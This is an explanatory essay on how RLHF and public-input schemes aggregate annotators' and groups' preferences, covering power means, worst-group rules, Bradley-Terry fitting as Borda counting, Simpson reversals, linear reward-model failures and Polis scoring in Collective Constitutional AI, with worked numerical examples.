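| Inside each group | Across groups | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no groups) | α = −1 | – | 0.956 |
| α = −1 | α = −1 | size | 0.956 |
| α = −1 | α = −1 | equal | 1.228 |
| ordinary mean | α = −1 | size | 1.381 |
| ordinary mean | α = −1 | equal | 1.645 |

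The last two rows show that size weights aren't enough; the same average must also apply at both levels. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) proves this kind of result for the same formula applied to a model's errors instead of its rewards. Its two-level version weights the groups by size and has one parameter for use inside groups and another across them. It equals the direct result when the two parameters are equal. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes a version with ordinary means inside the groups and equal weights across them, as in the last row. The groups can overlap, so a person who belongs to two of them counts twice.

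Sometimes there is a good reason to use different parameters within and across groups. Li and colleagues work with errors rather than rewards, so a positive parameter in their formula emphasises the worst-served cases, as a negative α does with rewards. But some of the worst-looking cases are just bad data, and a negative parameter in their formula reduces the influence of large errors. In a test on predicting the activity of chemical compounds, Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the training targets with random numbers, and a negative parameter cut the prediction error from 2.83 to 1.10. With two parameters, a developer can play down suspicious data inside each group and still protect badly served groups.

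### What Park and colleagues' axioms require

Park and colleagues justify the α rule with six axioms from social choice theory. Symmetry and continuity mean roughly what they mean in the Kolmogorov-Nagumo theorem. Monotonicity means that a response scores higher if one person likes it more and nobody likes it less.

Independence of unconcerned agents says that if a person gives two responses the same score, that score must not affect which of the two wins, whether it is 1 or 9. This axiom is closely related to merging because it lets us compare two responses using only one group's scores, if everyone outside the group is indifferent between them.

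The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle requires the combined score to rise when some reward moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, narrowing the gap between them without changing the total. Translation independence requires that adding a constant to the scores never change which response wins.

According to Park and colleagues, only the α rule and formulas that rank responses in the same way satisfy all six axioms. But the α rule satisfies one of them, the transfer principle, only when α is negative. For two people with scores of 0 and 4, replacing both scores with 2 raises the combined score from 0.67 to 2 when α = −1, leaves it at 2 when α = 0, and lowers it from 3.33 to 2 when α = 1.

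The other correction matters more for AI training. Park and colleagues state that translation independence holds even if each person's scores shift by a different constant, but it holds only if everyone's scores shift by the same constant. Suppose one annotator scores response X at 0 and Y at 1, while another scores X at 4 and Y at 1. With α = −1, Y wins 1 to 0.67. If we add 3 to both of the first annotator's scores, X wins 3.38 to 1.64. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, the two sets of scores describe the same preferences, because the gap between each annotator's scores for X and Y is unchanged.

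Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the result of the α rule, which also depends on a choice of zero for each annotator's scores. Park and colleagues assume in one theorem that everyone's reward function has the same lower bound. This gives everyone the same zero, but it also assumes that the worst possible response is equally bad for everyone. The ordinary mean avoids the problem because adding a constant to one annotator's scores changes every response's mean by the same amount.

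The effect of α also depends on the unit of the scale, so setting it to −0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 has the same effect as setting it to −0.01 on a scale from 0 to 100. Marichal reports Nagumo's result that, for positive ratings, the ordinary mean is the only Kolmogorov-Nagumo average that works the same way whatever the zero and unit of the scale. Park and colleagues mention a rival approach that requires independence of the unit instead of the zero. It leads to sums of powers of the scores, or to their product. The product resembles the rule that the consultation platform Polis uses across groups.

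### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers who want to protect minorities often work with groups instead of individuals. They average the ratings inside each group and choose the response whose lowest group average is highest. MaxMin-RLHF, a training method covered later, has this kind of objective. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in an international opinion survey as one group and tests several ways to combine the groups' rewards, including taking the lowest.

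This rule depends heavily on the choice of groups. Suppose four annotators rate A at 10, 2, 10 and 2, and all rate B at 5.

| Groups, by rating of A | Group averages for A | Lowest for A | Lowest for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {10, 2} and {10, 2} | 6 and 6 | 6 | 5 | A |
| {10, 10} and {2, 2} | 10 and 2 | 2 | 5 | B |

Each person's ratings and the group sizes are the same in both rows. The four people might come from two countries, each with one religious and one secular annotator. A wins if the developer groups them by country, but B wins if the developer groups them by religion.

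Taking the minimum of the group minimums avoids this problem. The lowest rating overall is also the minimum of its group, so it is always the lowest of the group minimums. Under both groupings, A's minimum is 2 and B wins. Group minimums can be combined without weighting them by group size. The Kolmogorov-Nagumo theorem doesn't cover the minimum because, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out, the theorem requires a strictly increasing mean, and raising any rating other than the lowest leaves the minimum unchanged.

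Taking the minimum of group averages uses one kind of average within groups and another across them, like the rows of the earlier table that didn't match. If a group contains ratings of 2 and 10, its average is 6, and taking the minimum across groups can't recover the 2.

Splitting a group can lower a response's lowest group average but never raise it, because a group's average lies between the averages of its parts. If everyone is in one group, the rule chooses the response with the highest mean rating, and if each person is in a separate group, it chooses the response whose lowest individual rating is highest. Between these extremes, whoever draws the groups decides how much protection the worst-off get and who counts as worst-off.

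A developer can protect badly served people without making the result depend on the grouping by applying the α rule directly to individuals. In the example, α = −0.1 gives A a score of 5.22, so A narrowly beats B. With α = −1, A scores 2.69 and B wins. Every grouping gives these same results if the developer weights groups by size when merging and uses the same α throughout. Someone still has to decide how much to favour the worst-off, but they now do so by choosing a published value of α instead of indirectly through the choice of groups.

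But this needs usable scores for individuals, and a single annotator may not have made enough comparisons to provide them. Park and colleagues give this as a reason for grouping similar people and fitting one reward function per group. Averaging within a group also removes some random error. A developer with little data per person may have to accept that the result depends somewhat on the grouping, and should then at least check whether other reasonable groupings give the same winner.

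### Should every group count equally?

The strongest practical argument for weighting groups equally is that the number of annotators in a group often reflects hiring rather than population. If 90 annotators come from a country where the contractor has an office and 10 come from an equally populous country, a direct average over all 100 overrepresents the first country. Equal weights correct this, but only because the populations are equal. If the second country had a ninth of the first's population, the direct average would already represent both in proportion. Weighting by population works in both cases, and it is compatible with exact merging if the developer gives each annotator a weight and sets each group's weight to the sum of its members' weights.

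Another argument is political and doesn't depend on hiring. If one model serves everyone, a linguistic or religious minority that makes up 10% of the population may lose every time it disagrees with the majority. Federal states often give small members more seats than their share of the population, partly to prevent this. Srewa and colleagues give every country the same weight in their averaging rule and describe the result as balanced representation, but warn that it may hide the needs of particular groups.

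However, equal weights make a person's influence depend on how many others are in their group. Splitting a group into several also increases its members' combined influence. If the 90 annotators in the first example had worked in nine groups of ten, the mean of the group means would have been 4.5 and B would have won. Equal weights therefore make most sense when the groups exist independently of the training process, as countries do, and least sense when a clustering method or the division of work among contractors creates them.

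The mean rating of a small group is also harder to estimate precisely. If individual ratings vary equally in both groups, the random error is about two thirds larger in the mean of the two group means than in the size-weighted mean, because ten people's ratings determine half of the result.

The case for protecting the worst-off group is that an average lets small benefits to many people outweigh serious harm to a few. Suppose 100 people rate a joke and a plain answer. Everyone gives the plain answer a 6. Ninety-five people give the joke a 7, but the other five find it insulting and give it a 0. The joke has the higher overall mean, 6.65 to 6. Under a worst-group rule, the plain answer wins if the five form their own group. Many developers of a system that talks to millions of people would accept a slightly duller answer to avoid insulting one person in twenty.

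In other cases, the same rule can give up a large gain for one group to avoid a small loss for another. It ranks a response that two groups rate at 4 and 4 above one that they rate at 3.9 and 9, however large the second group is. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off holds for a class of simple models. As their parameter puts more emphasis on the largest error, that error never increases, but the average error never decreases. A moderately negative α is a compromise that gives extra weight to low scores but still counts large gains for everyone else.

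Worst-off rules also give people a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues describe annotators who report how strongly they favour each of two answers, as shares that add up to 1. For each answer, the developer takes the lowest share anyone gave it, then rescales the two results to add up to 1. Suppose one annotator favours the first answer by 0.6 to 0.4, and everyone else favours the second by 0.8 to 0.2. If everyone is honest, the first answer gets 1/3. If the lone annotator instead claims to favour it by 13/15 to 2/15, it gets 0.6, the share that annotator wanted, however many people disagree. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect of their reports on others, which would remove the incentive but would be difficult to run.

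Finally, groups may use the rating scale differently. If one group rarely gives anything above 5 and another rarely goes below 6, the first group will almost always have the lowest average, and its preferences will decide nearly every case. The ratings alone can't show whether its members are getting worse answers or are just stricter. Subtracting each group's usual rating before comparing them would stop strict groups from dominating, but it would also erase the evidence that a group is badly served.

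## Does an ordinary reward model preserve what the groups agree on?

Most annotators choose between two responses instead of rating each one, and the reward model turns their choices into scores. Suppose a developer fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, and every one of these models puts response A above response B. Under ideal conditions, a single model fitted to all the comparisons also puts A above B, because a Bradley-Terry model then ranks responses as a Borda count would. It may not do so under the conditions in which developers actually train.

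### Fitting as a Borda count

In the ideal case, a developer has unlimited comparisons between candidate responses to one prompt, draws both responses in each comparison at random from the same distribution, and uses a reward model that can give every response any score. The Borda score of a response is then the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that, in this case, the best-fitting scores rank the responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

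The proof is short. Write σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that the model's predicted chance of y beating z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). If y wins more often than the model predicts, averaged over its opponents, then raising r(y) improves the fit. If y wins less often, lowering r(y) improves it. At the best fit neither change helps, so the actual and predicted win rates are equal:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

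The right-hand side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). The function f is strictly increasing and the same for every response, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s, and several people rediscovered it before Siththaranjan and co-authors restated the theorem for RLHF in 2024. We can check it on the nine-voter example of the conflict between Condorcet's principle and reinforcement. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the voters' 27 comparisons gives A a score of 0.77, C 0.62 and B 0, the same order as their Borda totals. A comes first even though C is the Condorcet winner. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability, in which a response that does fairly well against everything can outrank one that wins a particular contest.

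### When an agreed order survives

Now divide the annotators into groups, and suppose that every group compares responses drawn from the same distribution. If group g supplies a share w_g of the comparisons, the pooled win rate for any pair is the weighted average of the groups' win rates, so

Borda_all(y) = Σ w_g · Borda_g(y).

If response A has a higher Borda score than response B in every group, it also has a higher score overall, however the groups are weighted, so the pooled model ranks A above B. Ordinary training therefore satisfies reinforcement under these conditions, both for the order of any two responses and for the winner.

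This result lets us test Dai and Fleisig's version of reinforcement for reward models, which requires any agreed lead of more than ε to survive pooling. Their condition is trivial if the whole population counts as one of its own large subsets. Excluding the whole population hardly helps, because a subset that leaves out one annotator in ten thousand will nearly always give the same result as the whole.

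If we instead apply the condition to the groups of a given partition, ordinary training meets it under the ideal conditions when ε = 0, but can fail even under those conditions when ε is positive. Suppose there are two equal groups, and in both, A's fitted score is 1 higher than B's. The first group likes a third response, C, far more than either, and the second likes C far less. In the pooled data, A still beats B 73 per cent of the time, but C wins half its comparisons against each of them. The scores that best fit all three results put A only 0.63 above B. If ε is 0.8, both groups favour A by the required margin, but the gap in the pooled model is too small. The pooled model still ranks A above B, but the smaller gap affects how far training shifts the policy.

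### Averaging the groups' models

A developer with a reward model for each group may prefer to average the models' scores rather than train one model on everyone's pooled data. If every group's model scores A above B, the average does too. When the groups disagree, however, averaging and pooling can rank A and B differently.

Suppose three groups of equal size prefer A to B with probabilities of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20. A wins only 46 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled data favour B. The score gap that a Bradley-Terry model assigns to a probability p is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The three groups' gaps are 4.60, −1.39 and −1.39, and their mean is 0.61, which favours A. Averaging the three groups' models therefore predicts that people prefer A about 65 per cent of the time.

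In the terms of the Kolmogorov-Nagumo theorem, pooling takes the ordinary mean of the three probabilities, and averaging the reward models takes the mean on the log-odds scale. Averages of either kind can be merged exactly with others of the same kind, but the two kinds can give different results. Log-odds change very quickly near 0 and 1, so a nearly unanimous group has a large influence on the average of the reward models. If the first group had preferred A with probability 0.94 instead of 0.99, a difference of five answers in 100 comparisons, that average would have favoured B.

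One defence of averaging is that it accounts for strength of feeling. If everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and everyone in a group shares the same scores, then the average of the three models is the average benefit to the annotators, and A is the better response. Pooled comparisons can't show that A is better, because the pooled data would look the same if all three groups preferred A with probability 0.463, and the average would then favour B. Halpern and colleagues point out that combined win rates determine average benefit only if the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage in score, which isn't true of the Bradley-Terry model.

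But a group's win rate may be a poor measure of how strongly its members feel. If 99 people out of 100 slightly prefer A, the group's model gives A the same large lead as it would if they strongly preferred it. In that case, the averaged model treats widespread agreement as strong preference, and a culturally uniform group has more influence than a diverse one of the same size. A developer would need direct evidence of intensity, such as ratings, to tell whether a high win rate reflects strong preferences or only widespread agreement.

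### Groups that compare different pairs

The guarantee for pooling assumed that every group draws its comparisons in the same way. But contractors often receive different batches, and in online RLHF later annotators judge responses from a newer model. In the next example, nobody compares A with B directly, and the groups differ in how they divide their comparisons between A against C and B against C.

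| | A beats C | B beats C | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 | +0.81 |
| Group 2 | 30 of 100 | 2 of 10 | +0.54 |
| Pooled | 39 of 110 | 82 of 110 | −1.67 |

Both groups' models score A above B, but the pooled model scores B far above A, which is a Simpson reversal. Group 1 likes A and B much more than C, and group 2 likes them both less. Most of A's comparisons come from group 2 and most of B's from group 1, so the pooled win rates mainly reflect which group judged each response. Because the reward model is trained only on responses and choices, it attributes the difference to the responses. If training then uses β = 10 and the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, B ends up more than 18 million times as likely as A.

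More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because multiplying every count by 1,000 would leave all the scores unchanged. The ranking depends on whether each group supplies the same share of A's comparisons as of B's. If both groups had made equal numbers of each comparison, A would have beaten C 60 per cent of the time, B would have beaten C 50 per cent of the time, and the pooled model would have ranked A first.

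Having every group make the same comparisons is enough here because A and B are each compared with the same alternative, but it isn't enough in general. Suppose each of three groups makes 100 comparisons of A with C, 100 of C with D, and 100 of D with B.

| | A beats C | C beats D | D beats B | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99 | 20 | 20 | +1.82 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 99 | 20 | +1.82 |
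| Group 3 | 20 | 20 | 99 | +1.82 |
| Pooled, out of 300 | 139 | 139 | 139 | −0.44 |

Every group's model again ranks A above B, and the pooled model again reverses them. The numbers in each column are those of the three groups in the last section. Each group's gap between A and B is the sum of three log-odds, and one very lopsided comparison in A's favor outweighs two moderate ones in B's favor. Pooling averages the win rates first, so the option on A's side of the chain narrowly loses every comparison.

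The Borda theorem doesn't apply here because A is compared only with C and B only with D, so no single function f connects win rates with scores for both. This can't happen when annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. Real datasets are closer to the chain, since annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs and the model has to infer the rest.

Even groups with identical opinions can end up with different rankings if they see different responses, because a response's Borda score depends on which others it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that adding near-copies of one response, such as paraphrases, can also change the scores that ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting gives to others. The proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so someone must decide when two responses count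 as similar.

### When the model can't score responses freely

The third failure doesn't depend on which pairs each group compares. So far we have assumed that the reward model can give each response any score. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest model of this kind. The reward model scores a response by multiplying each of its numerical features by a weight and adding up the results. The paper assumes that each annotator also ranks responses by some weighted sum of the same features, and it calls this setting linear social choice. This corresponds to taking the features from a fixed language model and training only the reward model's last layer.

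In this setting, Ge and colleagues prove that a fitted reward model can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A to B. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss, which fitting minimises, and many other convex losses. This cannot happen with free scores, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score.

The following example adapts their proof. Three annotators compare responses that differ in length and accuracy. Two prefer longer and more accurate responses, but give accuracy three times the weight of length. The third cares only about brevity.

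| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to each of the two | Value to the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Zero stands for a typical length, so C′ is slightly shorter than C. Two more responses, A′ and B′, match A and B except that each is 0.01 shorter. All three annotators compare every pair.

All three annotators prefer C′ to C. It is a little shorter, which the third annotator likes, and a little more accurate, which matters more to the other two than the lost length. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model has a weight of about 0.46 on length and only 0.01 on accuracy, so it scores C′ below C.

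The model nearly ignores accuracy because of the comparisons among A, B and C. Each splits 2–1, so the fitted scores have to rise in two roughly equal steps, from C to B and from B to A. Length also rises in two equal steps, whereas accuracy rises in one step and then stays level. Length alone therefore fits the disputed comparisons almost perfectly, and the unanimous pair differs so little in either feature that it has almost no influence on the weights.

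(In the original proof, the majority gives the two features equal weight, under which they would actually prefer C to C′. Weights of 1 and 3 avoid the problem. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also note that the proof contains an incorrect value that can be corrected without affecting the theorem.)

We can read the theorem as treating each person as a group, but we can also put the two annotators who value accuracy in one group and the third in another. The members of each group then agree on every comparison, so a reward model trained on that group alone can match all its comparisons and rank C′ above C. The pooled model ranks C above C′, even though both groups judged every pair. A restricted reward model can therefore violate reinforcement even when the comparisons are perfectly balanced.

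Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that when annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction makes some of their choices look very unlikely, so fitting discourages large weights. The weights then behave as if their total size were limited. Frequent comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have the most influence on how fitting divides that total.

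It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Unanimity among thousands of annotators is rare, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, and developers usually train the features along with the weights. But five countries or three contractors agree much more often than all their members do, so the group version of the problem deserves more attention than the individual version. Hollender and Kraiczy make a similar point about Constitutional AI, in which a short list of written principles guides the comparisons. If we treat each principle as a voter, there are only a few voters, and they will often agree.

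### Larger models and balanced comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem as long as the model's size is fixed. Even when the reward can be a polynomial in the features, of any degree chosen in advance, they find three annotators whose unanimous preference the fitted model reverses. Their example needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is eight for degree 2. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of the parameters. In each case they add enough responses to use up the model's flexibility, then place two responses that everyone ranks the same way very close together. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

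These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not that they will be common for a large reward model, and the bad cases for a more flexible model should at least have to be more elaborate. But flexibility can also add error, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). The paper divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from majority cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce, and it tends to grow because richer features reveal cycles that coarse ones had hidden. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often smallest with a moderate number of features.

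Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear model is from what the annotators agree on. A linear model cannot produce every ranking. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. They therefore add a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. In the worst case, this total grows with the square of the number of responses. Corrections for known responses do not carry over to new ones, so Nasipuri and colleagues also propose fitting the linear part with a penalty for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a dataset of human judgments about deliberation, a model fitted this way violated 16 per cent fewer of these preferences than one fitted with ordinary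 linear Bradley-Terry training.

Another approach is to keep ordinary training and change the comparisons. If A and B are points in the space of features, the arrow from A to B has a direction and a length. For annotators who rank by weighted sums of the features, the direction alone determines who prefers B, but the length affects how much the comparison counts in the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the arrows are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length, a linear model fitted with any of a broad class of losses preserves every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that no one has compared. Spreading the directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths differ.

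For the Bradley-Terry loss, we can extend their result from individuals to groups. If the preferred response in a comparison leads by a score gap of u, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−u)) = log(exp(u/2) + exp(−u/2)) − u/2.

The first term on the right is the same for u and −u, so it doesn't depend on which response won. With evenly spread arrows of equal length, its total depends only on the overall size of the model's weights. The −u/2 terms add up to a reward for pointing the weights in the annotators' directions, with each annotator counting equally. The best-fitting weights therefore point in the direction of

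v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ,

where vᵢ is annotator i's own list of weights, scaled to length 1. The sum for everyone is the sum of the groups' sums. If every group's fitted model prefers B to A, each group's sum gives B the higher score, and so does the total. Even coverage thus restores reinforcement as well as unanimity.

It doesn't restore majority rule. If two annotators share one direction and a third has another, the sum points somewhere between them, and the fitted model will rank some pairs as the third annotator does. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this failure extends well beyond the Bradley-Terry loss. They also question whether it is a fault, because strict majority rule would require the model to switch completely from one direction to the other when support passes 50 per cent, and a compromise may be better.

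The revised version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves only the unanimity guarantee. The conference abstract claimed more broadly that uniform data recover the guarantees, and Dong and colleagues credit the paper with showing that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can enforce both unanimity and majority preferences. The revised paper suggests reweighting as a way for developers to bring real data closer to even coverage, but it does not prove how much reweighting is enough.

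### What majority labels change

Many developers fit the reward model to each panel's majority label instead of the individual votes. This brings back majority rule, perhaps unintentionally.

The Borda theorem shows what this does. Before the change, each response's win rate against an opponent could be anything from 0 to 1. Afterwards it is 1 if a majority prefers the response and 0 if a majority prefers the opponent. The average of these numbers is the share of opponents that the response beats by majority vote, so the fitted scores rank responses by how many majority contests they win. This is Copeland's rule, which always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Among the nine voters, ordinary fitting put A first. With majority labels C comes first, because it wins both its contests. (If the labels form a perfect ranking, the best-fitting gaps are infinite, and the developer needs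 a small penalty on large scores. This keeps them finite without changing the order.)

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on majority labels satisfies unanimity and several majority conditions when scores are unrestricted and every annotator gives a complete ranking. One of these conditions is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow the majority preferences whenever those form a ranking. With restricted scores, however, Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes override a unanimous one. They design a rule that satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It places responses in Copeland order as far as a linear model can while respecting unanimous preferences.

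Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice even though in theory it should violate majority rule. Labels are expensive, so developers usually pay only one annotator to judge each pair of responses. When exactly one annotator judges each pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so ordinary fitting is the same as fitting to majority labels. If the labels also form a ranking, the model recovers that ranking.

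This is correct, but each majority here consists of one annotator. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, a randomly chosen annotator will report the opposite 40 per cent of the time, and the theorem then guarantees that the model follows the wrong label. A real reward model also learns from similar pairs under many different prompts. Those pairs act much like repeated votes on the same question, so the win rates probably fall between 0 and 1 again, and the result moves back towards Borda.

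The explanation also doesn't help with groups, because if only one annotator judges each pair, two groups can never have judged the same pair. Each group's model then has to infer part of its ranking from chains of comparisons, which caused the earlier reversals. Xiao and colleagues themselves propose a fairness condition for subgroups, group preference matching, and report that RLHF does not satisfy it.

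### The price of majority rule

Restoring majority rule means giving up reinforcement, at least when majorities are counted across everyone, because Condorcet-consistent rules violate reinforcement. The nine-voter proof of this conflict uses only groups whose majorities form a ranking or a cycle. It therefore also applies to any rule with pairwise majority consistency, including the one Ge and colleagues designed, as long as the features allow every ranking of the three responses.

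The loss isn't limited to ties or to groups with cyclic majorities. Suppose ten annotators in two groups of five rank four responses.

| | Three annotators | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | D > A > B > C | B > C > D > A |
| Group 2 | C > A > B > D | B > D > C > A |

Now compare three ways of fitting a reward model to their comparisons.

| Training labels | Group 1 | Group 2 | All ten |
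|---|---|---|---|
| Every individual choice | D > B > A > C | C > B > A > D | B > C = D > A |
| Majority of the annotators in each column | D > A > B > C | C > A > B > D | B > C = D > A |
| Majority within each group, then both sets of labels | – | – | A > C = D > B |

With individual choices, both groups and the pooled model put B above A. With majority labels, both groups put A above B. But if the developer labels each pair by the majority of all ten annotators, the model puts B first and A last, even though A beats B by 6 to 4. A loses to C and to D by 7 to 3 because it wins narrowly against each of them in one group but loses 5–0 in the other. B loses narrowly to each of them in one group but wins 5–0 in the other, so it beats both by 7 to 3.

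The last row shows that the developer can keep both majority labels and reinforcement by taking majorities inside each group. Each group then supplies one label per pair, and the pooled win rates are averages of the groups' Copeland scores. If A wins more majority contests than B in every group, A also has the higher average, so pooling preserves the groups' agreement. However, the result no longer follows the majority of all annotators, as in the earlier example of nine annotators in three groups of three.

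The last two rows come from two natural ways of organising the same work. If every panel mixes annotators from both groups, the labels approximate the majority of all ten, and B comes first. If each contractor fills its panels from its own staff, the developer gets the bottom row, with A first and B last. The instructions, annotators and opinions are the same in both cases, and a dataset that records only the final label for each pair doesn't show which arrangement produced it.

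## How do real public-input schemes combine their groups?

AI developers have begun to ask members of the public how a model should behave. Besides ranking responses, participants may vote on general principles, rate criteria for a good answer or agree on a joint statement. Some schemes divide participants into groups and others count everyone together, and each uses a different rule to combine their judgments.

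### Collective Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a language model makes many of the comparisons, guided by a list of written principles called a constitution. Anthropic wrote the first constitution for its Claude models itself, then worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to have the public write another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

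The participants were 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that people who had never read about or discussed generative AI were left out. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. On average, each participant cast about 38 votes, covering at most one in seven of the remaining statements.

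The voting ran on a modified version of Polis, an online consultation platform that has also informed ridesharing policy in Taiwan. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and a clustering method divides the map into opinion groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, more than the number of participants the paper reports.)

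Each group contributed one number per statement, the estimated chance that a random member agrees with it. The score that merges these numbers, called group-aware consensus, is their product:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s in group 1) × P(agree with s in group 2) × …

The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that it estimates each group's chance of agreeing with a statement by dividing the group's "agree" votes by all its votes on that statement. It suggests adding 1 to the "agree" votes and 2 to the total, so that a group with no votes counts as 1/2. It multiplies the groups' chances together so that even one small group, if united in opposition, can keep a statement from scoring highly.

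Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches this score if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one would have scored too low, even though 89 per cent of all participants agreed with it.

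*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The cut-off was much stricter than a majority, but the objection holds for people who don't form an opinion group of their own. If a religious minority makes up a tenth of both opinion groups and opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.81 and enters the constitution.

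### Splitting a group changes the score

Each group counts once in the product, whatever its size. Suppose 90 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second agree with statement P, while 70 per cent of each group agree with statement Q.

| | Score of P | Score of Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Q |
| First group split into identical halves | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 | P |

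The votes are the same in both rows, but the first group's opinion counts twice after the split, so the statement it prefers moves ahead. The direct count depends on the group sizes. If the first group has 708 members and the second 386, P has 76 per cent support to Q's 70. If the sizes are reversed, P has only 64 per cent. The two-group product puts Q ahead in both cases, so group-aware consensus isn't decomposable.

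*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Sixty of 100 people approve a statement, 30 in each of two groups. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, the Polis score is 3/7 × 1, or 0.43. If they have 50 each, it falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Remesh, a platform the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so the same change of grouping raises its score from 0.43 to 0.60.

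A simple repair is to use a geometric mean weighted by group size, raising each group's rate to the power of its share of the participants before multiplying. With two equal groups, P then scores 0.67 and Q 0.70, and splitting a group into identical halves changes neither score. But the result still depends on the grouping when the parts of a group have different opinions, because the method uses an ordinary average inside groups and a geometric one across them. Using the geometric mean at both levels would remove this dependence, but with the absurd result that a single "disagree", which counts as 0, would make the whole product 0.

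The result for reinforcement is more mixed. Within one consultation, if both opinion groups agree with P more often than with Q, P has the higher product. This holds even if different people voted on the two statements, whereas a raw count of all the votes can then produce a Simpson reversal. This is an advantage because participants vote on so few of the statements.

Two separate consultations are a different case. Suppose two countries each run a Polis vote, and both have the same two opinion groups, with all four groups equal in size.

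| | P in groups 1 and 2 | Score of P | Q in groups 1 and 2 | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 65%, 65% | 0.42 | 100%, 40% | 0.40 |
| Country 2 | 65%, 65% | 0.42 | 40%, 100% | 0.40 |
| Both together | 65%, 65% | 0.42 | 70%, 70% | 0.49 |

P leads in each country, but Q leads when the countries are merged. The product penalises uneven support, and Q's support is uneven within each country but evens out in the merged data. This comparison keeps the opinion groups fixed. In practice, the clustering method would also draw new groups from the merged votes, which could change the scores again.

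The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and says in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to find them. Blair and colleagues therefore propose scoring statements without a fixed clustering. They split the participants by whether they approve a given statement, measure how well the statement being scored bridges the two sides, repeat this for every statement, and average the results. One version takes every pair of people who approve the statement being scored and adds up how often the two vote differently on all the other statements. In tests on French election data and a Polis debate about Seattle's minimum wage, their scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis score. But the average gives every statement equal weight, so a dispute counts for more when participants submit many statements about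 it.

### What the public constitution changed

Before training, researchers merged near-duplicates among the selected statements and reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced a constitution of 75 principles. Training did not weight the principles by their vote scores, so a statement that scored 0.96 got no more weight than one that scored 0.73. Huang and colleagues considered using the scores as weights but kept the simpler method, partly to stay close to Anthropic's usual training.

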